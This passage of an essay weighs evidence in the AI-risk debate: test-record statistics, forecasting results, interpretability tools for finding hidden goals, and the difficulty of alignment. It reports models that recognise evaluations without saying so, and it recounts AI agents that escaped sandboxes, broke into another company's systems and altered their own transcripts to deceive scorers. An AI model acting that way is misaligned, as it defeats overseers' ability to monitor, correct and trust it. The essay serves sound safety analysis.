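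Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off, but it can't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where people can see problems and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this hope to enslaving young dragons, who one day "will all look at each other and nod and then roast you," however slowly they grow up.

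If the argument about the middle range is right, AIs in that range should fail visibly and on a small scale, and repairs should carry over to later models. It would count against Barnett and colleagues if a model hid serious misbehaviour for months, or if developers had to invent a new repair for the same fault in every generation. Someone who answers each failure with "we'll fix it" but never says how many failures would be too many has a theory as hard to refute as the claim that a well-behaved AI is only pretending.

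### How far good behaviour should move a reader

Suppose a reader gives even odds to the two views and then learns that a new model behaved well in a test. The confident view gave this a probability of 0.9, and the cautious view gave it 0.6. The odds in favour of the confident view become

0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5

which is a probability of 60 percent. Bad behaviour would have moved the reader further. Its probability was 0.1 on the confident view and 0.4 on the cautious one, so the confident view would have fallen to 20 percent.

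Ten good results bring the odds to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1 (98 percent), only if each test gives bad goals a fresh chance to show. Suppose instead that, on the cautious view, the model has a 60 percent chance of hiding its goals well enough to pass every test and a 40 percent chance of failing the first one. On the confident view, it has a 90 percent chance of being sound and passing every test, and a 10 percent chance of having an obvious fault that the first test exposes. The first good result still raises the probability of the confident view to 60 percent, but later good results add nothing, because any model that passes the first test will pass the rest.

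Much of the argument over chatbots' good record depends on which calculation is more accurate. Millions of harmless conversations are strong evidence against careless or impulsive misbehaviour, but weak evidence against a patient model that understands its position.

### What a clean test record proves

If a model fails with probability p, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, testers need enough trials that a model failing that often would have passed them all less than 5 percent of the time:

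0.999ⁿ < 0.05

This takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

A failure rate of 0.1 percent would be excellent for a customer-service chatbot. But an AI with 1,000 real opportunities to seize control, and a 0.1 percent chance of taking each one, would have about a 63 percent chance of taking at least one.

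The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 trials are 30 situations reworded, and a model that passes one version always passes the others, the trials rule out only failure rates above about 9.5 percent. The bound also covers only conditions like those in the tests. Dubiński's models passed the ordinary questions but failed when asked to answer in Python, and no number of ordinary questions would have revealed that failure.

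Test awareness makes the record even weaker. Suppose a model recognises 95 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 150 of the 3,000 trials then show how it acts when it thinks nobody is checking. Even if it behaves well in all 150, testers can rule out only failure rates above about 2 percent. They also can't rely on the model to say which trials to discard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes cases from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

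The most important situation to test, one in which an AI could take over the world, is also the hardest to fake. Researchers can only stage such an opportunity, and a more capable model will be better at recognizing that it is staged.

### Looking for the deciding questions

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed about AI risk to work out together what evidence would change their minds. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records, and two experts from relevant fields. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly,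 so the results do not show what experts in general think.

The participants read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over the project, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, rather than the sceptics' arguments.

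Some of the gap comes from the definition of catastrophe, which included only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. A world in which AI ruled over billions of living people would not count. But when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32 percent and 1 percent.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement either, since each group could summarise most of the other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* contains one exception. The sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own first argument applied the same reasoning to extinction, which they said requires many things to go wrong.

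The groups considered about 250 questions whose answers would be known by 2030, and made forecasts on the best of them. The table gives each group's median estimates for five of these.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Their risk estimate if it does / doesn't | Sceptics: chance it happens | Their risk estimate if it does / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
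| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The US government requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

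The groups disagreed strongly about whether the US would require testing, but neither thought the answer would affect the risk. A theoretical solution to alignment would nearly end the concerned group's worries but would not change the sceptics' views. Each group would also learn a lot from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Relying on peers in this way is a reasonable shortcut, but if all the members of a group wait for one another, the group will be slow to respond to other evidence.

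The question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that, for a typical pair of opponents, the answer would reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

That is only about 5 percent of the gap, but no question could have closed much more of it by changing the sceptics' estimates. A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later. So someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't expect more than a 10 percent chance of seeing evidence that raises it to 1 percent.

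The groups were much closer about the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics 30 percent, that AI would lead to at least one very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. One sceptic said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later. Evidence that AI moves quickly from matching people to overpowering them could therefore reduce the disagreement much more than answers to most of the questions in the table.

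### What has happened since

AI has progressed faster than either group expected. In an earlier tournament by the same institute, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in 2025, so the superforecasters were off by ten years and the experts by five.

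The sceptics did better on another question. They gave AI a 20 percent chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, while the concerned group gave it 10 percent, and AI has since proved VP ≠ VNP. But the median sceptic had said solving such problems would raise the risk only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

The METR question has become much less hypothetical. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, and that METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Escaping a sandbox is a step towards what the question describes, but the answer is yes only if evaluators conclude that AI can also copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. If they do, sceptics who stand by their 2023 answers should raise their estimates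 about tenfold, which would still leave them near 1 percent.

The five alignment researchers in the table are Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Soares still expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and Christiano warned in November that AI might soon take over. Unless Soares or Christiano changes his mind by 2030, a "yes" would require all three of Nanda, Ngo and Shah. By the concerned group's own figures, a "no" should raise their estimate to about 32 percent.

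### Reading goals from the inside

Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, could provide evidence that behaviour can't if it produced a tool that showed a model's goals regardless of what the model wrote. A deceptive model can easily give the right answers, but faking the calculations that led to them would be much harder.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one such tool from two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of numbers from inside the model and describes them in ordinary language. The other reconstructs the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the numbers. Training does not directly require the description to be readable or true, but the researchers found that descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked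 important findings by other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and those agents did better than agents without it.

The value of a clean result depends on how often the tool detects a hidden goal. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a model has one, and the tool wrongly flags 5 percent of models without one.

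| Hidden goals that the tool catches | Chance that the model is sound after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 20% | 54% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 99% | 99% |

If a tool that catches 99 percent of hidden goals found none, that would strongly favour the confident side. Finding a hidden goal that nobody had planted would strongly favour the cautious side. But researchers can measure the catch rate only on goals they know about, mostly ones they planted themselves, and goals that a model developed on its own might be harder to find. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* makes the related criticism that people who want to rely on interpretability hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than their own method.

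Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help within 6 to 18 months rather than on explaining networks completely, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The company already runs monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but these tools are not reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Before that, Amodei had written that recent breakthroughs gave the original goal "a real chance of success". Interpretability is therefore close to providing useful warnings about particular models, but not a complete and trustworthy account of a model's goals.

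Some evidence is hopeful. The interpretability company Goodfire has reported that single neurons, the basic units of a network, are easier to understand than most researchers assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises the findings and notes that nobody knows whether the techniques work on the leading companies' private designs.

The need for such tools is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

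Investigators of the July break-in had to rely mainly on that kind of writing. Henry recounts that they had about 1,300 transcripts and could not run the main model involved. METR found that the agents had researched how to fake or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. The agents altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions anyone examining the model's internal activity.

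Both sides can cite this incident as evidence. The agents tried to conceal what they had done, as the cautious side had predicted. But people caught them, and OpenAI says its usual monitoring, which was not running, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

### Goals that survive growing ability

Companies release new models every few months, so evidence about whether models keep good values as they become more capable could arrive quickly. Researchers would need to measure a model's values in situations its developers had not trained it on, then repeat the measurement over several generations of models. Good values that remained stable, especially through training on the long projects that worry Hubinger most, would favour the confident side, while a steady drift towards gathering power would favour the cautious side. Stability alone would not be reassuring, because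 a model that holds firmly to a bad goal is harder to correct.

Even an unbroken series of models with good values would leave some doubt. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional rule of thumb, says that after n successes in n attempts, the probability that the next attempt will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten generations with good values, that probability is 11/12, so the risk that the next generation lacks them is about 8 percent. The rule also assumes that the next model resembles the previous ones, but the first model able to defeat humanity would differ from them in that crucial ability.

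### A frontier predictor without goals

If a version of Scientist AI matched the leading models and showed no sign of goals under inspection, that would be strong evidence that powerful AI need not be an agent. It would support Bengio's case more than Pinker's or LeCun's, because it would show that a special design works, not that ordinary development is safe. If a network developed its own goals despite being trained only to predict, that would greatly strengthen the cautious side's case, because this design is among the least likely to produce them.

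Neither result is close, since LawZero has no product yet and can't afford to train a predictor at the scale of the leading models. Small versions will provide evidence about whether the training method works at all, but much less about whether goals appear at larger scale.

### How hard the problem is

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, charted how difficult AI safety might be. His scale runs from trivial, through problems like building the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famous open question about the limits of computation), to impossible. A person's view is a probability distribution over this scale. Pinker compares AI safety to ordinary engineering, which puts most of his probability near the easy end, while Yudkowsky and Soares put most of theirs near the hard end.

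The scale helps to show why recent progress has changed so few minds. Suppose a reader starts with 20 percent on each level and learns that developers have removed most of the visible faults from models weaker than people. With invented figures for how likely this was at each level, the reader's view changes as follows:

| Difficulty | Chance of this progress | Probability before | Probability after |
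|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 99% | 20% | 26% |
| Steam engine | 90% | 20% | 24% |
| Apollo | 80% | 20% | 21% |
| P versus NP | 60% | 20% | 16% |
| Impossible | 50% | 20% | 13% |

The two hardest levels fall from 40 percent to 29 percent. This is evidence for the confident side, but it is far from ruling out the cautious one, because people on both sides expect visible faults in weak models to be the easiest part of the problem.

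People's opinions of the companies also depend on how hard they think the problems are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic looks great to anyone who believes the problems are hard but solvable with its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that.

Hubinger argues that if safety requires only training away faults that are easy to detect, the problem is relatively easy, and he doesn't expect developers to fail. But even a problem no harder than building a steam engine is dangerous if the first serious mistake is fatal. In 1769, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which earlier stationary steam pumps had never needed. He is said to have driven it into a wall, but he survived and could learn from the mistake.

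To tell an easy problem from a hard one, researchers need to know whether their methods work on faults they can't readily see. One team could give a model a hidden goal, and a second team could try to find and remove it without being told what it was. The first team would then check whether the goal was gone or only better hidden. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test with a deliberately misaligned model already covers the search step. If second teams kept succeeding as the models grew more capable and the goals harder to find, the cautious side should lower its estimates. If they kept reporting success while the goal remained, the confident side would have to trust testing and repair much less.
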